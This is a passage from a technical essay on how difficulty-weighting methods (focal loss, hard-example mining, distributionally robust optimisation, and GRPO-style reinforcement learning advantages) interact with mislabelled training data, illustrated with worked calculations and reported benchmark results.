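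Those easy items help counteract wrong labels. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", training on it makes the network more likely to call similar cats dogs, and training on correctly labelled cats makes it less likely to. At p = 0.9, the gradient from each correctly labelled cat is about 35 times smaller under focal loss than under cross-entropy. It grows as the network gets worse at classifying that cat, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.30, compared with 0.50 under cross-entropy. Focal loss therefore weakens the correction without removing it, so a wrong label can do more damage before the correctly labelled items counteract it.

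The choice of γ makes a large difference in the same batch.

| γ | Mislabelled share of total pull | Pull of a mislabelled item relative to a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 7.4% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 1.37 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 40.8% | 2.76 |

At γ = 5, the loss reduces the weight of hard examples as well as easy ones, so mislabelled examples gain weight relative to both. When Lin and colleagues used this setting, average precision fell to 32.2, though wrong labels may not have contributed to the drop.

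### Keeping only the highest losses

Hard-example mining is an older idea. In the mid-1990s, developers of face detectors collected the detector's false alarms, added them to the training set and trained again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, adapted the procedure so that it runs within every training step:

1. Take two images, which have about 4,000 candidate regions between them, and compute the loss of every region.
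2. Sort the regions by loss, and remove any that largely overlap a region with a higher loss.
3. Keep the 64 regions with the highest loss in each image, and update the network on those alone.

About 3% of the regions therefore supply the entire training signal. Mining raised mean average precision from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 detection dataset and average precision from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO. A network trained on a much larger sample of both easy and hard regions reached only 68.7 on VOC, so discarding the easy regions itself helped. In the one-stage detectors that Lin and colleagues studied, however, focal loss outperformed the best version of mining on COCO, 36.0 to 32.8.

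In the 1,000-item batch, hard-example mining can give mislabelled items a smaller or much larger share of the total pull than focal loss does, depending on the cutoff. If it keeps the 50 items with the highest loss, it selects the 10 mislabelled and 40 hard items, and the mislabelled ones supply 26% of the pull, almost the same as with focal loss. If it keeps 20 items, the mislabelled ones supply 59%. If it keeps 10, the network learns only from wrong labels.

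Shrivastava and colleagues measured their gains on ordinary detection datasets without added noise. The gains suggest that enough of the selected 3% of regions were correctly labelled for mining to help, but they don't show how many labelling errors would reverse the result. Mining also gave the lowest average loss over all the training regions, which Shrivastava and colleagues took as a sign of better training. That evidence would be weaker on a noisy dataset, because memorising wrong labels also lowers the training loss.

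### Weighting by how common a difficulty is

Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, tried to reduce the influence of both easy examples and outliers. They plotted the size of each example's gradient in a fully trained detector and found an enormous number of very easy examples, few of medium difficulty, and a somewhat larger group of very hard ones. Because the very hard examples were still hard at the end of training, the researchers regarded most of them as outliers, without checking the labels. They argued that forcing the model to fit these examples would make it worse on all the others.

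Their *gradient harmonizing mechanism* gives an example a low weight if many others have a similar pull. It measures the pull g as under cross-entropy, so g = 1 − p, and counts the examples near that value to obtain a density. The weight is

β = N / (density at g),

where N is the number of examples. Easy examples are crowded together near g = 0 and lose most of their weight. Very hard examples lose some weight if they are crowded together near g = 1.

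The method therefore restrains mislabelled items only when many of them share the same level of difficulty. The 1,000-item batch has only 10, so each gets four times the weight of a hard item, and together they supply 55% of the total pull. Hard items would get more weight in a real batch, because they would be spread over many levels of difficulty instead of sharing one. But the calculation shows that a rule designed partly to control outliers can increase the influence of rare errors.

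The method scored 35.8 on COCO, compared with 35.6 for focal loss, a difference too small to show that handling outliers mattered. *Decoupled Gradient Harmonized Detector for Partial Annotation* (2020) later introduced a method for images in which annotators had marked only some of the cells. According to the paper, the original mechanism reduces the weight of outliers only slightly. The new method measures density separately for clean and noisy examples, then lowers the weight of outliers among the noisy ones and raises it among the clean ones. It can therefore treat hard examples and errors in opposite ways, but only if the developer can first separate clean examples from noisy ones.

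### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The batch calculation implies that label noise should harm focal loss more than cross-entropy. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared these two losses, among others, in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*. They replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, of three runs.

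| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, focal loss | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.36 | 89.63 | 70.89 | 70.61 |
| 20% | 75.90 | 74.59 | 56.99 | 56.10 |
| 40% | 60.28 | 57.55 | 41.40 | 40.77 |
| 60% | 40.90 | 38.91 | 22.15 | 22.14 |
| 80% | 19.65 | 19.43 | 7.58 | 7.21 |

On CIFAR-10, focal loss was 2.7 points worse than cross-entropy at 40% noise, but it was already 0.7 points worse with correct labels, so noise accounts for about 2 points of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the differences between the two losses were about the same size as the variation between runs. Cross-entropy's own score on CIFAR-10 fell 30 points at 40% noise, far more than the gap between the two losses.

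Ma and colleagues also tried errors that follow a pattern, such as labelling trucks as automobiles and confusing cats with dogs. The two losses stayed within about a point of each other in accuracy on both photograph datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, focal loss did better, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the batch calculation. At a 40% error rate, its accuracy was 91.2%, against 85.7% for the other loss.

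These results are weak evidence about focal loss as detectors use it, because Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.5. In the example batch, that setting raises the mislabelled items' share of the pull only from 7% to 12%. The datasets also had high noise rates and roughly equal numbers of each class, while the calculation assumes a few errors among many easy items. A closer test would use γ = 2 on an unbalanced dataset with perhaps 1% of the labels wrong.

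Long training could also hide a difference between the losses. With 60% noise, networks trained with either loss began to overfit after about 25 passes through the data, but training continued for 120 passes on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100. Weighted and unweighted training converged in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, and if both losses here eventually lead the network to memorise the wrong labels, final accuracy is weak evidence of which did so sooner.

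A newer comparison also found that focal loss did no worse than cross-entropy on noisy labels. *LiLAW* (2025) introduces a method that adjusts each example's weight during training, and tests it with both losses on a version of CIFAR-100. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy was 75.20% with cross-entropy and 75.27% with focal loss. The reweighting could have compensated for a weakness in either loss, but subtracting its reported gains still leaves about 73.9% for cross-entropy and 74.1% for focal loss.

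The evidence therefore suggests that focal loss does a point or two worse in some settings and not measurably worse in others. Neither loss tolerates heavy noise. Bounded losses do better in Ma and colleagues' tests, but *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) shows that two losses designed for robustness also level off or lose accuracy late in training under several kinds of noise.

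### A limit on confidence

One reason for the small differences may be that focal loss also discourages overconfidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling until p = 1, so it rewards a network for raising p even after the network has classified an item correctly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that networks trained with cross-entropy become increasingly confident in their wrong answers on test images.

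They compared focal loss with cross-entropy by taking the ratio of their gradients. For each γ, focal loss has the larger gradient only when the predicted probability of the correct class is below a crossover point, which is about 0.4 for γ = 1 and 0.3 for γ = 2. The hard items in the example batch therefore kept almost exactly the same gradient with γ = 2 as under cross-entropy. At that setting, the focal loss gradient is at most about 22% larger below the crossover, but many times smaller at high confidence.

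The same ratio applies to wrong labels. When a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, focal loss pulls it towards that label slightly harder than cross-entropy would. Once the network has learned the wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.9, the pull is about 35 times weaker than with cross-entropy. Focal loss could therefore speed up the start of memorisation and still leave the network less certain of the wrong answer. Mukhoti and colleagues studied confidence on standard datasets, so this explanation of the noise results is plausible but not established.

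Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one network had a gap of 17.5 percentage points with cross-entropy and 5.1 with focal loss at γ = 3, while its error rate fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.75%. Rescaling each network's confidence using separate validation data gave much of the same benefit, reducing the gaps to 3.4 points with cross-entropy and 2.0 with focal loss. On a set of film reviews, focal loss increased the gap before rescaling from 7.4 to 16.1 points.

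Lower confidence can also be wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues note that focal loss, unlike cross-entropy, is not a proper loss in general. Suppose that many identical images have the correct label 90% of the time and the same wrong label the other 10%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 69%. The model still chooses the correct class, but its confidence no longer matches how often the label is correct.

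### Choosing questions that models cannot learn

Preferring hard examples can waste effort even when the labels are right. *Active learning* uses a model to help choose which unlabelled items people should label next, usually the ones it is least certain about. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight such methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

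To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25 to 30% of the questions, confidence started low and stayed low. The active-learning methods chose many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only as fewer of them remained.

Wrong labels explain little of this. Karamcheti and colleagues report that labelling errors were sparse in these datasets, and the methods choose questions before anyone has answered them, so a wrong answer could not have caused a question to be chosen. In a sample of 100 such questions from each of two datasets, all fell into a few groups. Some required the model to read text in the image, such as the first word on a black car, or to know what a symbol on a car's hood stood for. Others required several steps of reasoning, and others were ambiguous,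 such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

Most of the items in these groups are hard rather than faulty. A person can read the word on the car, but the models of the time could not learn to do so from a few more labelled examples.

The researchers then removed the questions with the lowest combination of confidence and variability. When they removed half the pool, active learning matched random selection with only a third to a half as many labels. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. This pattern supports their explanation, but the persistently difficult questions made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the questions removed when the pool was halved were of other kinds. The filter also relied on a model trained with all the answers, which a developer deciding what to label would not have.

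## Distributionally robust optimisation under label noise

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) derives its weights from the goal of doing well even if the mix of data changes after training, whereas focal loss and hard-example mining start from a rule for weighting items. For example, a group that is rare in the training data may be common where the model is used. DRO trains the model for the least favourable mix of data within some limit. This mix always has more of the items with high loss, including mislabelled ones.

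### Training for the worst mixture

Let P be the distribution of the training data, ℓ the loss and θ the model's parameters. DRO looks for the θ that minimises

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ)],

where E_Q is the average under Q, and Q can be any distribution within a distance ρ of P. Researchers often describe this as a game. An adversary changes the weights of the training items to make the average loss as high as possible, and the learner then reduces the weighted loss. The adversary can't add new items, and with ρ = 0 it can't change anything, which gives ordinary training.

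*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over the tail, the fraction α of items with the highest loss. With 10,000 items and α = 0.1, the 1,000 items with the highest loss each get a weight of 10 and the rest get zero, so training on CVaR amounts to hard-example mining with a fixed share of the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, write it as

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] },

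where the best η is the loss that separates the tail from the rest. The value of α can come from the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. If every group makes up at least 10% of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the worst 10% of items. A low CVaR therefore protects every group, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which.

The other common form, *χ²-DRO*, limits how unequal the weights can be. If r is an item's weight, scaled so that equal weighting gives r = 1, the average of ½(r − 1)² must not exceed ρ = ½(1/α − 1)². The worst-case weights are zero for items whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η and proportional to ℓ − η above it. Unlike CVaR, which weights everything in the tail equally, χ²-DRO gives the most weight to the items with the highest losses.

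### How much of the tail can be wrong

In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 2% mislabelled, errors could make up at most 20% of the hardest tenth. In general, if the noise rate is ε and the tail is the hardest fraction α of items, errors can make up at most ε/α of the tail. Once ε reaches α, the tail can consist entirely of errors.

Protecting a rarer group requires a smaller α, which raises the maximum share of the tail that errors can fill. Researchers use CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to train models to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. If α matched the blond men's share, errors could fill almost 60% of the tail, compared with 5% at α = 0.1. In their experiments, the best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.25, far above the smallest group's share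 of the data.

χ²-DRO can concentrate the weight much more. A formula in the same paper gives the share of the weight on errors in an extreme case, where all errors have the same high loss and all sound items have none. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Noise rate | Weight on errors, CVaR | Weight on errors, χ²-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 20% | 100% |

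In practice, correctly labelled items have some loss, so errors would get a smaller share of the weight. Developers can also compensate with a larger α. On CelebA, χ²-DRO performed best at α = 0.25, where the same formula gives errors 44% of the weight at 2% noise.

### The early warnings

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, argued that this kind of DRO does more harm than good in classification. They began with the error rate, where each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0. The adversary can then only move weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the number of mistakes. With CVaR at α = 0.1, error rates of 3% and 4% become worst-case rates of 30% and 40%. Models therefore rank the same by worst-case error as by ordinary accuracy, until the worst-case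 rate reaches 100%.

Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and with such a loss DRO does change the outcome. Hu and colleagues proved that if DRO training of a model with a single output score settles at a solution, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle there too. A steeper loss multiplies each item's gradient by a factor that never falls as the item's loss rises. For example, AdaBoost's exponential loss is steeper than LogitBoost's logistic loss, so DRO moves a classifier in AdaBoost's direction and makes it more sensitive to outliers.

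The theorem about error rates doesn't rule out DRO helping particular groups. DRO's adversary can pick out any set of items, while a developer usually cares about a few real groups. Two models with the same overall error rate can differ greatly in accuracy on blond men, for example, and DRO may produce the better one, though this isn't guaranteed. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the adversary with assumptions about how the data could shift.

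In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues applied χ²-DRO to fairness when the developer does not know each person's demographic group. According to Zhai and colleagues, Hashimoto's team left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and withstand outliers.

### Removing and adding errors on COMPAS

To test whether outliers caused DRO's poor results, Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. It had 5,049 training items, and race and sex defined four overlapping groups. They trained a small neural network separately with ordinary training, CVaR and χ²-DRO. Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO loss fell steadily on both training and test data, so the instability did not come from a failure to minimise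 it.

They then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 items with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch on the rest. Five rounds of this removed 1,000 items. On the remaining 4,049, both forms of DRO became accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in the trimmed set at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

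The flipped labels are good evidence that noise harms DRO more than ordinary training, because nothing else changed. The trimming results are harder to interpret, because repeated trimming deletes correctly labelled cases along with any real errors. An ordinary model gets about 31% of the COMPAS test cases wrong, and many of these are probably people whose behaviour could not be predicted from their records. Trimming deletes such cases even though their labels are correct. Removing the worst-fitting fifth of a dataset would probably steady any method that concentrates on poor fits, whether or not the labels were wrong. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete sound items and miss some outliers.

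### Dropping the highest losses first

Their own method, DORO, builds the trimming into each training step:

1. Draw a batch of n items and compute their losses.
2. Sort the items by loss and ignore the εn items with the highest.
3. Find the threshold η for CVaR or χ²-DRO from the remaining items.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss of those items.

The developer has to choose ε, since the true noise rate is unknown. On CelebA, where batches had 400 items, the best settings for the CVaR version were ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2. Each step therefore ignored the two items with the highest loss and trained on about the next 80. As in Freund's later boosters, the weight is low for easy items, high for difficult ones and zero for those with the most extreme losses. An item ignored in one step can be used in a later one if its loss has fallen.

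In a batch of 1,000 items with 20 wrong labels, CVaR with α = 0.1 trains on the 100 items with the highest loss, of which up to 20 are mislabelled. DORO with ε = 0.02 first drops the 20 items with the highest loss. If 15 of those are mislabelled, at most 5 errors remain among the 98 items it then trains on, or about 5%. The other 5 dropped items are hard cases with correct labels that the model could have learned from.

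Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Average | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| COMPAS | Worst group | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
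| CelebA | Average | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, concentrating on the tail helped the worst group despite the noise. Plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 12, and CVaR-DORO improved the worst group further while recovering most of the lost average accuracy. On COMPAS, plain CVaR did worse than ordinary training on both measures. A likely reason is that an ordinary model does very badly on some CelebA groups, while on COMPAS the worst group was only half a point below the average, so focusing on the tail could gain little and still exposed the model to outliers.

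The evidence for DORO's filter is weaker with χ²-DRO. On CelebA, the filter raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points. DORO also has one more setting than plain DRO, and the researchers tuned every setting for worst-group accuracy, which gave DORO more chances at a good result.

With α held at 0.2, CVaR reached 49.9% on the worst group of CelebA and CVaR-DORO reached 72.2%. That is a surprisingly large gain from ignoring two images in every 400. One possible explanation is that the CVaR model classified about 95% of images correctly, so most of its tail consisted of images it already got right, which had little influence on training. A few wrong labels could then have had far more influence than their number suggests. But the estimate of 0.5% noise comes from the value of ε that worked best, not from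 a check of the labels, so the ignored images may also have included hard ones. Worst-group accuracy fell again when ε was too large.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Zhai and colleagues trained these models without group labels, but used group labels on validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. This choice matters because accuracy varied so much during training. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 9 points for ordinary training, 21 for CVaR and 17 for CVaR-DORO.

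They also tried keeping the version with the highest average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA with α = 0.2.

| Training method | Version chosen with group labels | Version chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 |

Without group labels, ordinary training did best. Choosing the version with the lowest CVaR on validation data, with or without DORO's filter, did not change this. Hu and colleagues' theorem on error rates implies that no selection rule without information about the groups can be provably better than average accuracy. A developer who wants DRO's benefits for a rare group therefore needs at least a validation set that identifies the group's members.

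### Two explanations for the same data

Zhai and colleagues also proved limits on what any method can achieve. They assume that the average of ℓ^(2k) on clean data is bounded, so very high losses are rare. A model that exactly minimises the DORO version of CVaR then has a clean-data CVaR that exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times ε^(1 − 1/(2k)). For χ²-DRO, the exponent is ½ − 1/(2k). With k = 2, halving the noise rate ε reduces the bound by about 40% for CVaR but only 16% for χ²-DRO.

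A matching lower bound proves that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof compares two models on data where a small fraction of items is unusual. For example, suppose 2% of items are unusual and α = 0.1. Model A has a loss of 10 on the unusual items and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 1 on everything.

| What the unusual items are | CVaR of model A on clean data | CVaR of model B on clean data | Better model |
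|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but hard | 2 | 1 | B |
| Errors | 0 | 1 | A |

If the unusual items are sound, they fill a fifth of the tail, and A's CVaR is 10 × 0.02/0.1 = 2. If they are errors, they don't belong in the clean data, and A is perfect. The dataset is the same in both cases, so the learner is wrong by 1 in one of them, whichever model it chooses. More data from the same source would not help. Only outside information, such as an expert's review of the unusual items, could settle the choice.

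### A filter that keeps the errors

The upper bound applies to a model that minimises DORO's objective exactly, but the algorithm may not find that model. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call the algorithm a heuristic and describe how it can fail on a task as simple as estimating the average of a set of points. In their example, the loss is the squared distance between a point and the current estimate, and α = 1, so DORO drops the farthest points and averages the rest.

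Suppose 98% of the points are clean, and each consists of 10,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true average is the origin, and nearly all clean points lie about 100 units from it. The other 2% are outliers, all at one position 100 units along the first axis. The average of all the points is 2 units along that axis, so the outliers are 98 units from it and a typical clean point is slightly more than 100. When the algorithm drops the 2% of points farthest from this average, it drops clean points and keeps the outliers, and the new average moves slightly closer to the outliers. In general, if a fraction ε of the points are outliers, the error is at least ε times the square root of the number of dimensions.

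The algorithm fails to discard the outliers because they are consistent with each other and have already pulled the estimate towards themselves. Wrong labels that follow a pattern could affect a classifier in the same way, since a model that has partly learned the pattern gives those labels a lower loss than some hard items. The counterexample does not contradict DORO's gains on CelebA, because it has no tail to focus on and its outliers are in an unlikely position. However, it shows that the proof gives no guarantee for the algorithm that produced those gains.

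Li and colleagues change both parts of the method. They use Wasserstein-1 DRO, in which the adversary can move items' inputs by a limited average distance but can't reweight the items. For linear models such as logistic regression, the worst-case loss is the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's coefficients, so items with high loss get no extra weight. To limit the influence of corrupted data, the algorithm looks for directions in which the points are unusually spread out and reduces the weight of the points responsible. In the example above, the variance is about 197 along the first axis and about 1 along any other, so the outliers are easy to find.

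The error is provably at most proportional to the square root of ε and does not grow with the number of dimensions. The proof covers linear models with certain convex losses, but not neural networks. The adversary also differs from the one in CVaR and χ²-DRO, which address poor performance on rare groups. A model that is safe against small changes to its inputs may still do badly on such a group.

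Combining the two kinds of robustness can easily make the effects of label noise worse. Li and colleagues examine an earlier proposal, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, in which the adversary can replace a fraction ε of the data as well as move it. When the permitted movement shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a variant of CVaR, which favours the training items with the highest loss. They argue that the method suits outliers in the data a model is later used on, not errors in its training data. Other recent work keeps the filter. For example, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) extends a Bayesian form of DRO with a step that removes poorly fitting observations during training.

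### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Developers who know the groups in their training data can give more weight to whole groups instead of to the individual items with the highest loss. *Group DRO* minimises the average loss of the worst group, so a mislabelled item counts only as one member of its group. If labels are wrong at random and equally often in every group, giving one group more weight doesn't change the share of errors in the training signal. But a group with more wrong labels than the others can have a persistently high loss for that reason alone, and group DRO will then keep giving it extra weight.

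When the groups are unknown, *two-stage methods* try to find them through a first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) collects the training items that an early version of the model gets wrong, then trains again with extra weight on them. It works well on datasets such as Waterbirds, which shows land birds and sea birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the bird in the training data, so a model can rely on it, and most of its mistakes are then birds on mismatched backgrounds.

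Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested two successors to this method that retrain only a network's last layer. RAD retrains on all items but gives extra weight to those that a deliberately simple first model got wrong. SELF retrains only on the network's highest-loss mistakes, balanced by class. The researchers flipped labels at random in the retraining data and compared both methods with ordinary group weighting, which gives smaller groups more weight and requires correct group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

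| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weighting | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Without noise, SELF was the best of the three. With 10% of the labels wrong, it misclassified more than 90% of the images in the worst group, while guessing would misclassify half. This is probably because the mistakes with the highest loss were nearly all birds that the model had classified correctly but whose labels had been flipped, so the last layer learned to give the opposite answer. RAD declined more slowly, perhaps because the items outside the error set stayed in training and counteracted the flipped labels. Group weighting lost less than 7 points even at 30% noise.

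The damage differed between datasets. On CelebA, RAD lost only 2 points at 10% noise but fell to zero at 20%. On a coloured version of MNIST, neither method lost more than about 5 points at any noise rate. The noise rates were high, so the results are weak evidence about a dataset with 1% or 2% of its labels wrong.

Stromberg and colleagues point out that even a first model that resists label noise puts mislabelled items in the error set, because it correctly disagrees with their flipped labels. END, a method by Oh and colleagues, avoids this by selecting items on which the first model is uncertain, whether or not its answer matches the label. On Waterbirds, END reached 81.8% at 30% noise, far above RAD and SELF, but only 82.8% without noise, about 8 to 10 points below them. Selecting by uncertainty discards some label information that is useful when the labels are right.

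Stromberg and colleagues instead repair the labels before looking for mistakes. They replace each image's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. With random noise below 50%, most neighbours of a typical image have the right label. After this step, RAD reached 86.9% and SELF 82.4% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. The step hardly hurt either method when the labels were already correct.

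The repair relies on a network trained on clean labels and was tested on random noise. If annotators mislabel the same kind of image in the same way, the neighbours share the error and the vote keeps the wrong label. A vote can also overwrite correct labels. On the coloured digits, where small clusters of one class probably lie close to the other, using too many neighbours made the repaired labels less accurate. A rare group that resembles the other class could lose its correct labels in the same way.

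## Difficulty weighting in reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

Boosting, focal loss and DRO train a model on the recorded answers, so a wrong label can affect the model every time its item comes up. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and a wrong key can reward an answer only if an attempt matches it. Wrong keys therefore do much less damage on some problems than wrong labels do in supervised learning, but on other problems difficulty weighting greatly magnifies the effect of a single unlucky match.

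### Learning from marked attempts

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can check, such as mathematics with numerical answers or code with tests. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training program converts each reward into an *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

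Difficulty weighting enters through the formula for the advantage. Let r be an attempt's reward and p̂ the observed pass rate, meaning the fraction of the group's attempts that succeeded. Three methods compute the advantage differently:

- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"): r − p̂
- GRPO: (r − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂))
- MaxRL: (r − p̂) / p̂

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO omits this division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which divides by the pass rate and so gives extra weight only to the hard ones.

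In all three methods, a group whose attempts all get the same mark has no effect on the model. A fourth method, DAPO, discards these groups and samples other problems until it has enough groups with mixed marks. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO differ here only in how they treat the standard deviation of a group's marks, which is zero when the marks are all the same.

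### Weights as functions of the pass rate

With many attempts per problem, each method follows the gradient of the pass rate p, multiplied by a weight w(p). Plain reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward, has a weight of 1 at every pass rate, and so does Dr. GRPO.

| Pass rate | Expected reward and Dr. GRPO: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Limit of MaxRL: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
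| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

The weight 1/p comes from maximising log p instead of p. This is the same as minimising cross-entropy, with the pass rate in place of the probability of the recorded answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expands the logarithm as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Plain reinforcement learning reduces only the first term, the chance that a single attempt fails. MaxRL also reduces later terms, and can include more of them as the number of attempts grows. With T terms, its weight is (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p, which equals 1 for T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T increases.

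### One success in eight attempts

Suppose a model solves one problem in one of eight attempts and another in four of eight. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update for a whole problem equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average directions of the successful and failed attempts. The same algebra gives the update for the other two methods. The last two columns of the table are calculated on the assumption that the difference between the average directions is equally large for both problems.

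| Method | Advantage of a success, one of eight | Advantage of a success, four of eight | Size of the problem's update, one of eight | Size of the problem's update, four of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| MaxRL | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL all reinforce a success more strongly when it is the only one in eight attempts than when it is one of four. But under Dr. GRPO and GRPO, the harder problem has less influence overall than the one that the model solves half the time. GRPO upweights hard problems only in comparison with plain reinforcement learning. MaxRL gives the harder problem more influence because it moves the model towards the average successful attempt, so one success in eight can change the model as much as several would.

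The number of attempts also limits how far the weights can rise. As the pass rate falls towards zero, the average weight approaches the advantage of a single success. With eight attempts, this is 0.875 for Dr. GRPO, 2.65 for GRPO and 7 for MaxRL. The large-group formulas give far higher weights at a pass rate of 1%, 10 for GRPO and 100 for MaxRL. With 64 attempts, the limits rise to about 7.9 for GRPO and 63 for MaxRL.

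### What the weights do to a wrong key

When the key is wrong, p is the probability that an attempt matches the key's wrong answer. The effect of the key depends on p.

Suppose a random wrong key matches one attempt in a thousand. A group of eight attempts then has a 0.8% chance of containing a match, so more than 99% of groups give no learning signal. Supervised learning lacks this protection, because if a classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy pulls it towards that label with a strength of 0.999 each time the item comes up. In a model with a single score per problem, the average pull would be about 0.007 with MaxRL and about 0.003 with GRPO.

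This protection comes from the small number of attempts, not from MaxRL's objective. With 1,000 attempts per problem, about 63% of groups would contain a match. With enough attempts, MaxRL would treat the wrong key just as cross-entropy treats a wrong label.

When the answer key is wrong, a rare match is a false positive, and difficulty weighting amplifies it. Suppose the model attempts the cookie question eight times. Seven attempts give 14, the correct number of bags, and one gives 2, which matches the wrong key. GRPO gives the wrong attempt an advantage of 2.65 and each correct one −0.38. MaxRL gives them 7 and −1. DAPO would discard the question if all eight attempts answered 14, but it keeps this group because one attempt matches the key.

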